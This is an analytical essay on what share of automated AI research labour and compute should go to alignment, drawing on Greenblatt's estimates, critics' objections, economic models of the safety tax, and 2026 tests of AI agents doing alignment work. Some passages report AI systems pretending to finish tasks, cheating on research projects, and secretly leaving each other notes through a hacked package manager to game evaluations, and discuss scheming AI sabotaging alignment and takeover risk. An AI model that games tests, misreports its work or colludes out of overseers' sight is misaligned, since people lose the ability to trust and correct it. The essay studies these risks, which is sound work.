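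But the alignment researchers improve too. Greenblatt guesses that AI one standard deviation above DAI does as much as DAI running 3 times as fast, and AI two standard deviations above DAI does as much as DAI running 10 times as fast. He assumes capability rises at a steady pace, so each standard deviation takes equally long. If the whole rise takes *T* years, the copies do *T*/3 × (40 + 120 + 400) serial years of work, or about 187*T*. They reach 20 years when *T* is about 0.11, or 39 days.

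| Stage | Speed compared with a human | Calendar time | Serial work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DAI to 1 standard deviation above | 40 times | 13 days | 1.4 years |
| From 1 to 2 standard deviations above | 120 times | 13 days | 4.3 years |
| From 2 to 3 standard deviations above | 400 times | 13 days | 14.3 years |
| Total | | 39 days | 20 years |

Greenblatt's own answer was about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He didn't show how he got it, but the difference may come from how the speed rises. In the table, the speed jumps at the start of each stage. If it instead rises smoothly, passing 3 times DAI's speed at one standard deviation and 10 times at two, it reaches about 30 times at three. The 20 serial years then take about 0.056 years.

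In either case alignment needs weeks instead of half a year, and Greenblatt guessed there was maybe an 80 percent chance that things would be fine. If the true threshold is 39 days rather than 18, his assumptions should give a chance somewhat below 80 percent, but still well above the 35 percent he started from.

Most of the work in the table is done in the last 13 days by AI already far more capable than DAI, and that AI has to be trustworthy too. DAI has to align the first successors after only 1.4 serial years of research, and the total is 5.7 years by the time the next generation arrives. Greenblatt's rule tests alignment only once, at the end, although he acknowledges that in practice alignment and capabilities would advance together. In a later essay for Redwood Research, he similarly suggests that the AIs may get only a year or two of serial work before they build systems one standard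 deviation more capable, so they would have to improve alignment bit by bit.

He gave a newer estimate of the speed of progress in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026. He expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and then to make perhaps four or five years of ordinary progress in a single year. At that rate, AI would make roughly half a year of ordinary progress in 39 days. Alignment would then fail his test only if that were enough to take AI from DAI to three standard deviations above it. Progress might be faster than the year's average just after automation, though, which would leave alignment less time.

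If the 80 percent chance holds regardless of how the company used its budget before the handoff, the chance of passing both stages is 24 percent with the expected use (0.30 × 0.80) and about 60 percent with ideal use (0.75 × 0.80). On these numbers, most of the danger in the expected case is that the company fails to get the first DAI right, while people still do part of the safety work and can decide what the AI systems study.

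### What the share changes

In the second half of the calculation, the alignment share determines how many copies work on alignment, but not how fast each one works. If 5 percent of the AI researchers is 100,000 copies, the company has 2 million in total. Doubling the share would put 200,000 copies on alignment, but 20 serial years of work would still take 39 days. Capabilities research would hardly slow down, because its share of the labour would fall from 95 percent to 90, a loss of only about a twentieth.

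The share matters more if the company runs fewer copies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, so 5 percent would be only 15,000, and it would need to assign a third of them to alignment to reach 100,000. Greenblatt's DAI arrives about three years later than Agent-4, and by then a company may well have enough compute to run millions of copies. But he says only that 5 percent would "probably" be more than 100,000.

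The share also determines how much compute the alignment researchers have for experiments. Compute may limit them more than the number of copies does, because thinking 40 times as fast as a human doesn't make a training run finish 40 times as soon. Greenblatt allows for compute bottlenecks when he estimates how much faster the successors work, but he applies DAI's full 40-fold speed to all of its research. If alignment depends on long experiments, 20 serial years of research could take much longer than he calculates.

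His basic reason for optimism is that improving AI gets harder, so capabilities research will need more and more labour to reach a dangerous level. Alignment gets one hour of labour for every nineteen that go to capabilities, so the more labour capabilities research needs, the more alignment gets in total. Under his rule, alignment needs 100,000 copies working for 20 years, or 2 million years of work. Capabilities research would get 38 million years of work in the same time. If it needed only 10 million to reach three standard deviations above DAI, alignment would get just over half a million of the 2 million it needs.

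A key question for Greenblatt was therefore how much labour it takes to reach each new level of capability, compared with the labour needed to make AI at that level safe. He had no estimate of this ratio and no general formula for how the risk changes with the share that goes to alignment.

### How much labour alignment needs

Habryka noticed that the new estimate involved far less labour than Greenblatt's original example. The original had a million AIs working for 100 years each, or 100 million years of research. The new estimate had 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, or 2 million years, which is one-fiftieth as much. Habryka had objected to the original figure and still found it unrealistic without a slowdown. He also disagreed with the new estimate, but he didn't find it obviously wrong, as he had the original.

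Greenblatt replied that he had chosen the larger number as a clear case in which people would no longer rely on anything like current techniques, while the smaller was perhaps his best guess at how much labour would remove most of the risk. He added that a factor of fifty was within his margin of error. The part of the gap that comes from running more copies in parallel might also matter less than it appears, because extra copies may bring sharply diminishing returns unless AI systems can coordinate much better than people do.

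That margin of error is large enough to change the result. If alignment needs 100 serial years, the three-stage calculation gives 0.54 years instead of 0.11. Greenblatt thought AI three standard deviations above DAI would probably arrive before then, and his odds imply only about a one-in-three chance that alignment would be ready in time.

A higher share could close only part of the gap. Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million would take half of a pool of 2 million, ten times the original share. The remaining factor of five is in serial work, so the company could get it only with faster researchers or more time.

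Soares doubts the approach more fundamentally. In the discussion under Raemon's post, he wrote that he was sceptical that lots of "dumb labor" could add up to a solution. He also doubted that finding problems would let people fix them, or that humans could tell when the research was on the right track. If he is right, no share would be large enough until people understand the problem much better. Greenblatt can't answer this objection with his calculation, because he starts by assuming that some definite amount of AI labour is enough.

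Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, replied to Soares that much will have changed by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. He thought these changes would substantially reduce the risk of takeover but wouldn't necessarily make the outcome safe. Evidence from current models can't easily settle the disagreement, because it concerns work that no AI can yet do.

### Whether alignment gets worse feedback

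Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought the 60 percent was far too high. He argued that companies will have to learn how to get good judgement from their AI on hard-to-check research anyway, because they will need it for capabilities research. The main difference is that a scheming AI might sabotage alignment research but not capabilities research, and Greenblatt had already assumed that DAI isn't scheming when he gave the 60 percent figure.

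Greenblatt answered that capabilities research has better feedback. A company can more easily measure whether a new training method makes a model better than whether a model will stay trustworthy after a handoff. He compared this with hiring, where people who do conceptually difficult alignment research may need to care more about its purpose than people who improve training methods.

Shah agreed that feedback is better for capabilities today, mainly because capabilities researchers can work with existing models while alignment researchers have to wait for the models they are worried about. But he expected this difference to be much smaller once DAI exists. Greenblatt thought some of the difference would remain. If DAI studies scheming in a system three standard deviations more capable, the system will try to hide the behaviour DAI is looking for.

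Shah agreed with this for research that needs real schemers, but pointed out that much alignment research doesn't. Without real schemers, researchers can still develop ways for AI to help people supervise other AI, make basic progress in interpretability on ordinary models, and test control methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Shlegeris cautioned that it is unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk from scheming.

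The argument about what people can verify also applies before DAI. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon argues that people don't know how to check whether human alignment research is useful, let alone grade it automatically. A company that can't grade the work has trouble training AI to do it well.

By August 2026 Greenblatt had more experience to support his side. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems were more likely than his human colleagues to pretend they had finished a task, especially when he pushed them to the limit of their abilities. He expected companies to make fast progress on the parts of AI research that they can verify, while safety work, which is harder to check, fell behind. Shah's point still has some force, because customers also want AI that admits when it has failed, and Greenblatt said that AI systems were getting better at this. But if the gap persists until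 DAI arrives, an hour of AI labour will produce less progress in alignment than in capabilities, and 5 percent of the labour will produce less than 5 percent of the progress.

### Groups of AI that go astray

Greenblatt also worried that if a very large number of AI systems worked together for the equivalent of decades, their shared ideas and habits might drift in a way that ruins alignment but leaves capabilities research productive. Shah replied that the drift could just as easily ruin capabilities research and leave alignment intact.

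Greenblatt argued that the risk exists even if the two kinds of drift are equally likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that only alignment research goes wrong and a 10 percent chance that only capabilities research does. The first still adds 10 percentage points to the risk of takeover. He conceded that the second might reduce the risk elsewhere by giving alignment more time, depending on whether the next company has the same trouble. Shah accepted this reasoning but thought the numbers were too high. He expected drift to affect both kinds of research or neither in most cases, because they have a lot in common.

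Two examples from the August 2026 interview suggest that bad habits spread among AI systems. When Greenblatt had many AIs work on a research project together, one would sometimes cheat by delivering a scheme that didn't do what he had asked, and the others would build on it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, described a second case, which OpenAI had just disclosed. Over several weeks, AI systems inside the company had secretly used a hacked software package manager to leave each other notes that helped them do well on evaluations.

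These examples support Greenblatt's general worry, but they don't settle his disagreement with Shah. False evaluation results mislead both capabilities and alignment researchers, but a capabilities team will probably notice when its new model performs badly in use, while an alignment team may have no such check before it is too late.

The work in Greenblatt's rule lasts 20 serial years, so the AI systems would have to stay trustworthy for that long or learn how to along the way. In his essay for Redwood Research, he guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AI that can safely match top human experts for even a month. He thinks extending this to a decade would be easier, because the AI systems could help.

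### Slow takeoff and hard alignment

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised the last main objection. Greenblatt had treated the amount of labour that alignment needs as fixed and only the speed of takeoff as uncertain. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to being far more capable than any human. Lifland argued that the two are probably linked. If extra labour does little to speed up capabilities research, takeoff will be slow, but extra labour will probably do little to speed up alignment research too. Alignment researchers would then have more time to solve a harder problem.

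This link makes the outcome more certain in one direction or the other. Suppose, for example, that a slow takeoff allows 60 serial years of alignment research and a fast one allows 15, and that each is equally likely. Suppose also that alignment needs either 10 or 40 years of research, again with equal odds. If takeoff speed and difficulty are independent, alignment fails only when takeoff is fast and alignment needs 40 years, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time. If alignment always needs 40 years when takeoff is slow and 10 years when it is fast, it always succeeds.

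Suppose instead that alignment needs 20 or 80 years. If its difficulty is independent of takeoff speed, it succeeds only when takeoff is slow and the problem is easy, which happens 25 percent of the time. If the two are linked, it never succeeds. Lifland's correction would therefore raise Greenblatt's 80 percent if alignment keeps up in the typical case, and lower the estimate of anyone who thinks the typical case is a failure.

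Greenblatt mostly agreed that the link exists and said that his analysis left it out. He added that the link might be weaker if intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers can largely discover from first principles, because takeoff could then be fast and alignment hard at the same time.

### From a fixed share to a required one

In his later essay, Greenblatt drops the assumption of a 5 percent share and asks how much effort it takes to keep each new generation of AI safe to rely on, relative to the effort spent making it more capable. Redwood Research calls this ratio the deference-goodness tax. A 5 percent share is enough if the ratio is at most about 5.3 percent (5 divided by 95). If safety needs as much effort as capabilities, the share has to be 50 percent, and if it needs ten times as much, 91 percent.

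Greenblatt doesn't know how high the tax will be. It could be negligible, if people or AI systems find methods that keep working as AI improves, or it could be as much as ten times the capabilities effort. He expects it to become small eventually, but it might require a lot of total effort from a company before then. He also expects extra AI labour, as opposed to extra compute, to help safety work more than capabilities research, so the tax may fall as AI labour becomes abundant.

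He is more optimistic in the essay about what happens after a successful handoff. He puts the first AI systems' chance of managing the risks at perhaps more than 90 percent if they are good enough and the company has a small or moderate lead time, such as a month, to spend on safety before a rival catches up.

This estimate assumes different conditions from the 80 percent, so it is not an update of it. In the essay, the AI systems decide how to divide effort between safety and capabilities, and they can look for ways to gain more time. In the 2025 calculation, the company makes them put 95 percent of the effort into capabilities, whatever they advise. Greenblatt warns in the essay that a real company might do something similar by ignoring advice to slow down, which would destroy some of the handoff's value.

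He remains worried about getting to that point. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a rough plan he and a co-author drafted for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its rivals. The company would use most of its lead to pause just before the handoff and leave some for the AI systems afterwards. Even so, the roadmap describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. That can be consistent with the 90 percent if most of the risk comes before the handoff, as it does in his 2025 figures when the budget is used as expected.

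Greenblatt hasn't ruled out failure at the second stage either. In the August 2026 interview, he said it wasn't hard to imagine careful, well-aligned AI systems taking over the research and then telling the company that they couldn't align their successors in time.

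## How strongly the outcome depends on the share

Greenblatt had no general formula for how the risk changes with the share of AI labour that goes to alignment, but a simple model gives one. The model uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. It illustrates which assumptions make the share important and which make it matter much less.

### A formula for keeping up

Suppose a company has an amount *N* of AI labour. It gives a fraction *s* to alignment research and the rest to capabilities research, and progress in each field is proportional to that field's labour raised to the power *p*. If *p* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the progress. If *p* is below 1, returns diminish, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. Doubling the labour then gives about 1.4 times the progress when *p* is 0.5, and about 1.2 times when *p* is 0.3.

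The difficulty of alignment relative to capabilities, *D*, is the amount of alignment progress a company needs for each unit of capabilities progress. Units are chosen so that equal labour brings equal progress in both fields. If *D* is 1, the problems are equally hard, and if *D* is 0.3, alignment needs 30 percent as much progress as capabilities.

Alignment research makes (*sN*)^*p* of progress while capabilities research makes ((1 − *s*)*N*)^*p*. Alignment keeps up if the first amount is at least *D* times the second. Dividing both sides by *N*^*p* leaves

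(*s*/(1 − *s*))^*p* ≥ *D*

In this model, growth in the total amount of AI labour can't make up for giving alignment too small a share, because it speeds up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor. A company with 25 times as much AI labour solves alignment problems faster, but it also reaches new levels of capability faster, and each level brings new alignment problems.

Solving for *s* gives the smallest share that is enough, which is *D*^(1/*p*) / (1 + *D*^(1/*p*)).

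| Relative difficulty of alignment (*D*) | Share needed if *p* = 1 | Share needed if *p* = 0.5 | Share needed if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 91% |

Diminishing returns help alignment if it is the easier problem, because it can then be the smaller field, and a smaller field makes more progress per hour of labour. They hurt alignment if it is the harder problem, because it then has to be the larger field, and its additional researchers achieve little.

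Lower values of *p* also make difficulty matter more. If alignment turns out to be twice as hard as expected, it needs 2^(1/*p*) times as much labour for each hour spent on capabilities. That is twice as much when *p* is 1, four times as much when *p* is 0.5, and ten times as much when *p* is 0.3. At that last value, a company unsure whether *D* is 0.3 or 2 could need to spend either 2 percent or 91 percent of its labour on alignment.

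### From 3 percent to 20

Consider a company that raises alignment's share of its AI labour from 3 percent, the figure in *AI 2027*, to 20 percent.

| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in alignment progress relative to capabilities | 8.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Slowdown in capabilities research | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| Hardest problem that 3% can keep up with | *D* = 0.03 | *D* = 0.18 | *D* = 0.35 |
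| Hardest problem that 20% can keep up with | *D* = 0.25 | *D* = 0.50 | *D* = 0.66 |

Raising the share from 3 to 20 percent changes the outcome only if the true difficulty, *D*, lies between the values in the last two rows. If alignment is easier than that, 3 percent is already enough, and if it is harder, even 20 percent is too little. If *D* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10, with each doubling equally likely, the chance that it falls between those values is 30 percent when *p* is 1, 15 percent when *p* is 0.5 and 9 percent when *p* is 0.3.

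With strong diminishing returns, the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is and much less on the share. But at *p* = 0.5, increasing the share would slow capabilities research by only about 9 percent, so a step that used to take a year would take about five weeks longer. That delay is worth accepting for even a 9 percent chance of turning failure into success.

The higher the share already is, the more a further increase slows capabilities research. Going from 3 to 20 percent helps almost entirely by speeding up alignment research. Going from 50 to 80 percent at *p* = 0.5 speeds up alignment research by only 26 percent and slows capabilities research by 37 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the slowdown.

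### Different returns in the two fields

The total amount of AI labour cancels out only if both fields have the same *p*. If alignment has the exponent *a* and capabilities has the exponent *c*, the condition becomes

*N*^(*a* − *c*) × *s*^*a* / (1 − *s*)^*c* ≥ *D*

Suppose a 5 percent share is just enough for alignment at first, and the company's AI labour then grows 100-fold. If *a* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5, the share needed rises to 14 percent. If the two exponents are swapped, it falls to 2 percent. A small difference in returns can therefore matter as much as a large change in the share, if the labour grows enough.

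Nobody has good data on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, mainly scores on capability tests, may not show this. It proposes that companies collect other data, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour.

The fields may also differ in how much of the work AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, the human tasks eventually limit total output. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed what the human staff would achieve alone, multiplied by (1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ)), where *h* is the fraction of tasks that only people can do. The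 number σ measures how well more output on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

Tadepalli applies this limit to AI research as a whole, but one can also apply it to each field separately. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks in capabilities research and half of those in alignment. Capabilities research could grow to at most about 370 times what its human staff would achieve alone, and alignment research to only six times. Once alignment research was close to its limit, a larger share of AI labour would add almost nothing. Teaching AI to do half of the remaining alignment tasks would raise that limit to 35 times. OpenBrain faces a similar limit in *AI 2027*, where thousands of AI researchers have to wait for ten people to judge their work.

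### Serial work and minimum scale

In the simple model, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling their speed, because both double the labour. This is wrong for serial work, such as the 20 serial years of alignment research in Greenblatt's estimate.

Suppose that capabilities research at its current speed leaves time for only 15 serial years of alignment research. Raising alignment's share from 3 to 20 percent at *p* = 0.5 adds alignment researchers but doesn't make any of them work faster. It helps only by slowing capabilities research by 9 percent, which extends the 15 years to about 16.5. To reach 20 years by raising the share alone, the company would have to give alignment 45 percent of its AI labour.

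Some research also needs a minimum amount of compute. Suppose a convincing test of an alignment method requires training a model on 50,000 H100-equivalents for a month. The invented developer from earlier has 500,000 H100-equivalents for research and gives 2 percent of them, or 10,000, to alignment. Its alignment team would need five months for one test, even if it did nothing else, and by then the company might have replaced the model it was worried about. At 10 percent, the test would take a month. Raising the share from 2 to 10 percent could therefore help much more than the smooth formula implies, because it would make such tests practical.

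Growth in compute might solve this problem without changing the share. If 50,000 units remain enough, a company whose compute quadruples can run the test four times as fast with the same 2 percent share. But if the test only convinces people when the model is nearly as large as the company's newest one, the minimum compute needed grows along with the company, and the share matters again.

Growth in AI labour helps most if alignment takes a fixed amount of work, because even a small share of a fast-growing total may then be enough to finish it before the company's models become dangerous.

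### Findings that serve both fields

In the simple model, each hour of research advances either alignment or capabilities. In practice, alignment research often makes AI models more useful too. If an hour of alignment research advances capabilities a fifth as much as an hour of capabilities research does, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) in the formula becomes *s*/(1 − 0.8*s*).

At a share of 20 percent this hardly matters, since the ratio only falls from 0.25 to 0.24. It matters a lot when alignment is hard. If *D* is 2 and *p* is 0.5, the share needed rises from 80 percent to 95 percent. If *D* is 2 and *p* is 0.3, no share is enough, because capabilities would advance too fast even if the whole workforce did alignment research. The company would have to choose different alignment projects or do less research overall.

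Spillovers from capabilities research to alignment reduce the gain from raising alignment's share, and they matter most when that share is small. If every hour of capabilities research does as much for alignment as 0.02 hours of alignment research, a company that gives alignment 3 percent of its research effort makes as much alignment progress as it would with nearly 5 percent and no spillovers. Raising the share to 20 percent then multiplies alignment's relative progress by 2.3 at *p* = 0.5, compared with 2.8 without spillovers.

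### AI researchers without chips for experiments

The formula also treats labour as the only input, but alignment's share of the AI researchers can differ from its share of the experiment compute. How much that matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Researchers with few chips might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But if every idea needs a large test, they will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

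Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the output, and at 0, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It uses 27 observations, each giving estimated headcount, wages, research compute and chip rental prices for one company in one year. The elasticity is inferred from how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies that can easily substitute compute for labour should buy much more compute per employee.

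They fitted the same data in two ways and got opposite results:

- In the first, research depends on labour and the raw amount of research compute. The elasticity is 2.58, so the two inputs replace each other easily.
- In the second, research depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

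The results differ because a fixed amount of computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. In the second version, more efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because companies also use them to make their best models more powerful, which raises the standard a near-frontier experiment has to meet.

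The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year look very different, with only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute going to final training runs, though the categories don't match exactly. The headcounts also include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job postings. But if the first version were correct, adding the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed its result so much.

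The effect of an alignment budget depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose a company has a balanced supply of both, and alignment gets 20 percent of its AI researchers and 2 percent of its experiment compute, while capabilities gets the rest. If the elasticity is 2.58, alignment makes as much progress relative to capabilities as it would with about 9 percent of both. If it is 1, the equivalent share is about 7 percent. If it is 0, the equivalent share is a little over 2 percent, and nine tenths of the alignment researchers add nothing.

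Tadepalli's model doesn't resolve this question either. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could limit AI progress.

A shortage of chips might slow alignment research less than capabilities research, since much alignment research uses small models. But if alignment researchers have to confirm their results on the newest models, they will need a substantial share of the experiment compute as well as the labour.

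### Safety tax functions

The simple model has a single difficulty, *D*, for the whole intelligence explosion. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the difficulty change as AI improves. The safety tax is the spending that safety needs relative to spending on capabilities, the same kind of ratio as Redwood Research's deference-goodness tax. A safety tax function gives the tax at each level of capability.

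A tax of *t* corresponds to a share of *t*/(1 + *t*). Cotton-Barratt measures the tax in inputs, so it already includes diminishing returns. In the simple model, the tax needed is *D*^(1/*p*).

Some problems are "once-and-done". Engineers can handle noisy signals with error-correcting codes, for example, and the overhead stays small as the technology grows. Other problems, such as computer security, are ongoing because new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to attack it. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes still reduce efficiency slightly, and many individual security flaws have clean solutions. The formula for keeping up describes a purely ongoing problem with a constant tax, whereas the tax for a once-and-done problem falls towards zero after someone finds the solution.

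Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak technology needs few safeguards. It would then rise to a peak while people are still finding out how to make the technology safe, and settle at the level needed to apply what they have learned. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether companies and governments can coordinate to commit the resources required, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains at the end.

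A sudden peak in the required safety tax can take up a large share of new spending, because the tax is the ratio of total safety spending to total capabilities spending to date. Suppose a company has spent 1,000 units on capabilities and 50 on safety, a tax of 5 percent. The next level of capability takes another 100 units and needs a tax of 20 percent, so the company must have spent 220 units on safety by then. Of the next 270 units, 170 have to go to safety, which is 63 percent. If the company had spent more on safety than it needed to earlier, keeping the tax at 20 percent from the start, it would need only 20 more units for safety. A share that looks generous in ordinary times may therefore be far too low during a jump in capability.

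Safety is also a matter of degree, so one can draw a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. If the curves are close together, a slightly larger share makes the technology much safer. If they are far apart, even a large increase in the share might reduce the risk only modestly. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the curves may be far apart for AI because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

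### When the tax is likely to peak

A second essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024), applies the idea to AI. AI differs from most technologies because it can do both the research that makes it more capable and the research that makes it safer. If companies learn to automate capabilities research faster than safety research, the tax rises, since each dollar spent on capabilities buys more progress. If safety research becomes easy to automate first, the tax falls.

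Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems about as capable as humans would struggle to build an independent power base or to run a secret laboratory with enough compute to compete with the leading companies. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, people and earlier AI systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory and practice of aligning systems smarter than themselves.

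AI may be superhuman in some research fields while still poor at others, so some fields may advance faster than the rest. This could favour either safety or capabilities, but capabilities research will probably benefit first, because it has better measures of success to train AI on and may need less of the philosophical judgement required to recognise which directions are safe.

Will Aldred, a commenter on the essay, doubted that strongly superintelligent AI would have this judgement, because AI did much better in fields with clear right answers. He gave a 30 or 40 percent chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent without special effort from its developers, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers nobody can test yet. Developers could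 train this skill on artificial examples where they know the answers. The tax should eventually fall if Cotton-Barratt is right, but it could stay high for much longer if Aldred is, and then a company that cut its alignment share after the expected peak would be making a mistake.

Companies might also lower the tax by using expensive, specially designed AI agents only for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes. If those agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and did 1 percent of the work, total costs would rise by 9 percent. This lowers the cost of using safe systems but not the cost of the research needed to build them, and it depends on identifying the dangerous tasks in advance.

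### From the share to a probability of catastrophe

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan calculates how the probability of catastrophe changes with the share. The model begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts. At first the company gives 50 percent of all its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The probability that people permanently lose control of AI during the 18 months is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

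Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute and comes, for instance, from studying the models the company already uses. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent therefore doubles only that half, which increases total learning by 50 percent. The amount learned depends on safety's share of compute rather than the absolute amount, so growth in compute doesn't help safety research here either.

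Gan then moves compute from customers to safety, which doesn't slow capabilities research at all. Raising the safety share from 5 percent to about 14.5 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Changing how productive safety research is has a larger effect:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if safety gets 5% | Risk if safety gets 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 98% | 97% |
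| Half the baseline | 94% | 88% |
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 51% | 31% |

Nearly tripling the share reduces the risk by 17 percentage points in the baseline case, but by only about one point when safety research is a quarter as productive. The company in the last row is safer with a 5 percent share than the baseline company is with a 14.5 percent share. As in the simple model, the share makes a big difference only if the difficulty is in the right range.

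The assumption that growth in compute doesn't help safety research matters about as much as the share. In one variant, the half of the learning that needs compute also grows with the square root of the company's total compute. The risk at a 5 percent share then falls from 75 to 59 percent, almost as much as it falls when the share nearly triples.

The risk also depends on the timing of the share, not only its average. A constant share of 14.8 percent leaves the risk at 58 percent. A company can instead give safety 26 percent until AI is 30 percent of the way to the final capability level, and 5 percent after that. Customers lose the same amount of service overall, but the risk falls to 52 percent, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger and customers lose less while the models are weaker. The advantage depends partly on early findings remaining useful for much more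 capable models.

If the company halves capabilities research's share of compute from 50 percent to 25, it reaches the final level after 22 months instead of 18. The delay is small because research speed depends on the square root of compute, and because total compute doubles every six months, so the delayed research soon has more chips.

All of these percentages follow from assumed inputs, including the returns to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* presents them as consequences of a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. They are more useful for comparing the effects of different assumptions than for choosing a share.

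### What rivals do to the share

The models described so far cover a single company. When several compete, the share depends partly on what the others do. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager in which each rival divides its spending between safety and performance. Safety spending determines the probability of a disaster, and performance determines how well a company competes. The safety tax is the competitiveness each company loses by spending on safety instead of performance.

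The number of companies also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed. If that is right, ten medium-sized companies would together devote a smaller share to alignment than one large company with the same total resources, even if their managers cared equally about safety.

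Faster safety research doesn't necessarily stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to maximum speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

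In some equilibria, the two firms pause together while AI is only slightly ahead of safety, but race if AI gets too far ahead. There can also be an equilibrium in which both always develop at full speed, because neither gains by slowing down alone. When the risk rises in proportion to AI's lead, this equilibrium can exist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. A larger alignment share would bring safety closer to that speed, but the firms might still race.

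## What extra AI labour buys in alignment research

Giving alignment a larger share of AI labour and compute makes AI safer only if AI labour produces progress on alignment. In 2026 several groups tested how well it does this by having AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, run whole research projects. The agents did very well at some alignment work but much worse on projects where they had to invent something new or judge for themselves whether their work was good.

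### Training out ten known faults

The most detailed test on alignment work is the August 2026 project by Chen and colleagues. They chose ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and had a team of five AI agents train each fault out of a small model. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and each cost about $4 per hour of work. The small models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

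Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the team's five agents then worked in a loop. It read the survey and its teammates' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper on the method and its data before seeing any result. A separate copy of Claude read the code and blocked anything that broke the rules. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, a separate program scored the result, and the agent posted the result on a shared team forum. A team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if its scores levelled off.

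The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods trained the small model on its own outputs. The winning method for deception is one example. The small model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would give a different answer if a user offered it a tip or planted a false claim in the text. The agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, and the model learned to confirm the true statement and correct the false one. Training it to ignore tips and planted claims altogether would also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions.

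Chen and colleagues measured success by the closed fraction, the part of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. The geometric mean penalises a method that does poorly on one benchmark. For example, closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. A method failed outright if it clearly reduced the model's scores on college-level knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

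| Fault | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power | 162 | 41% |
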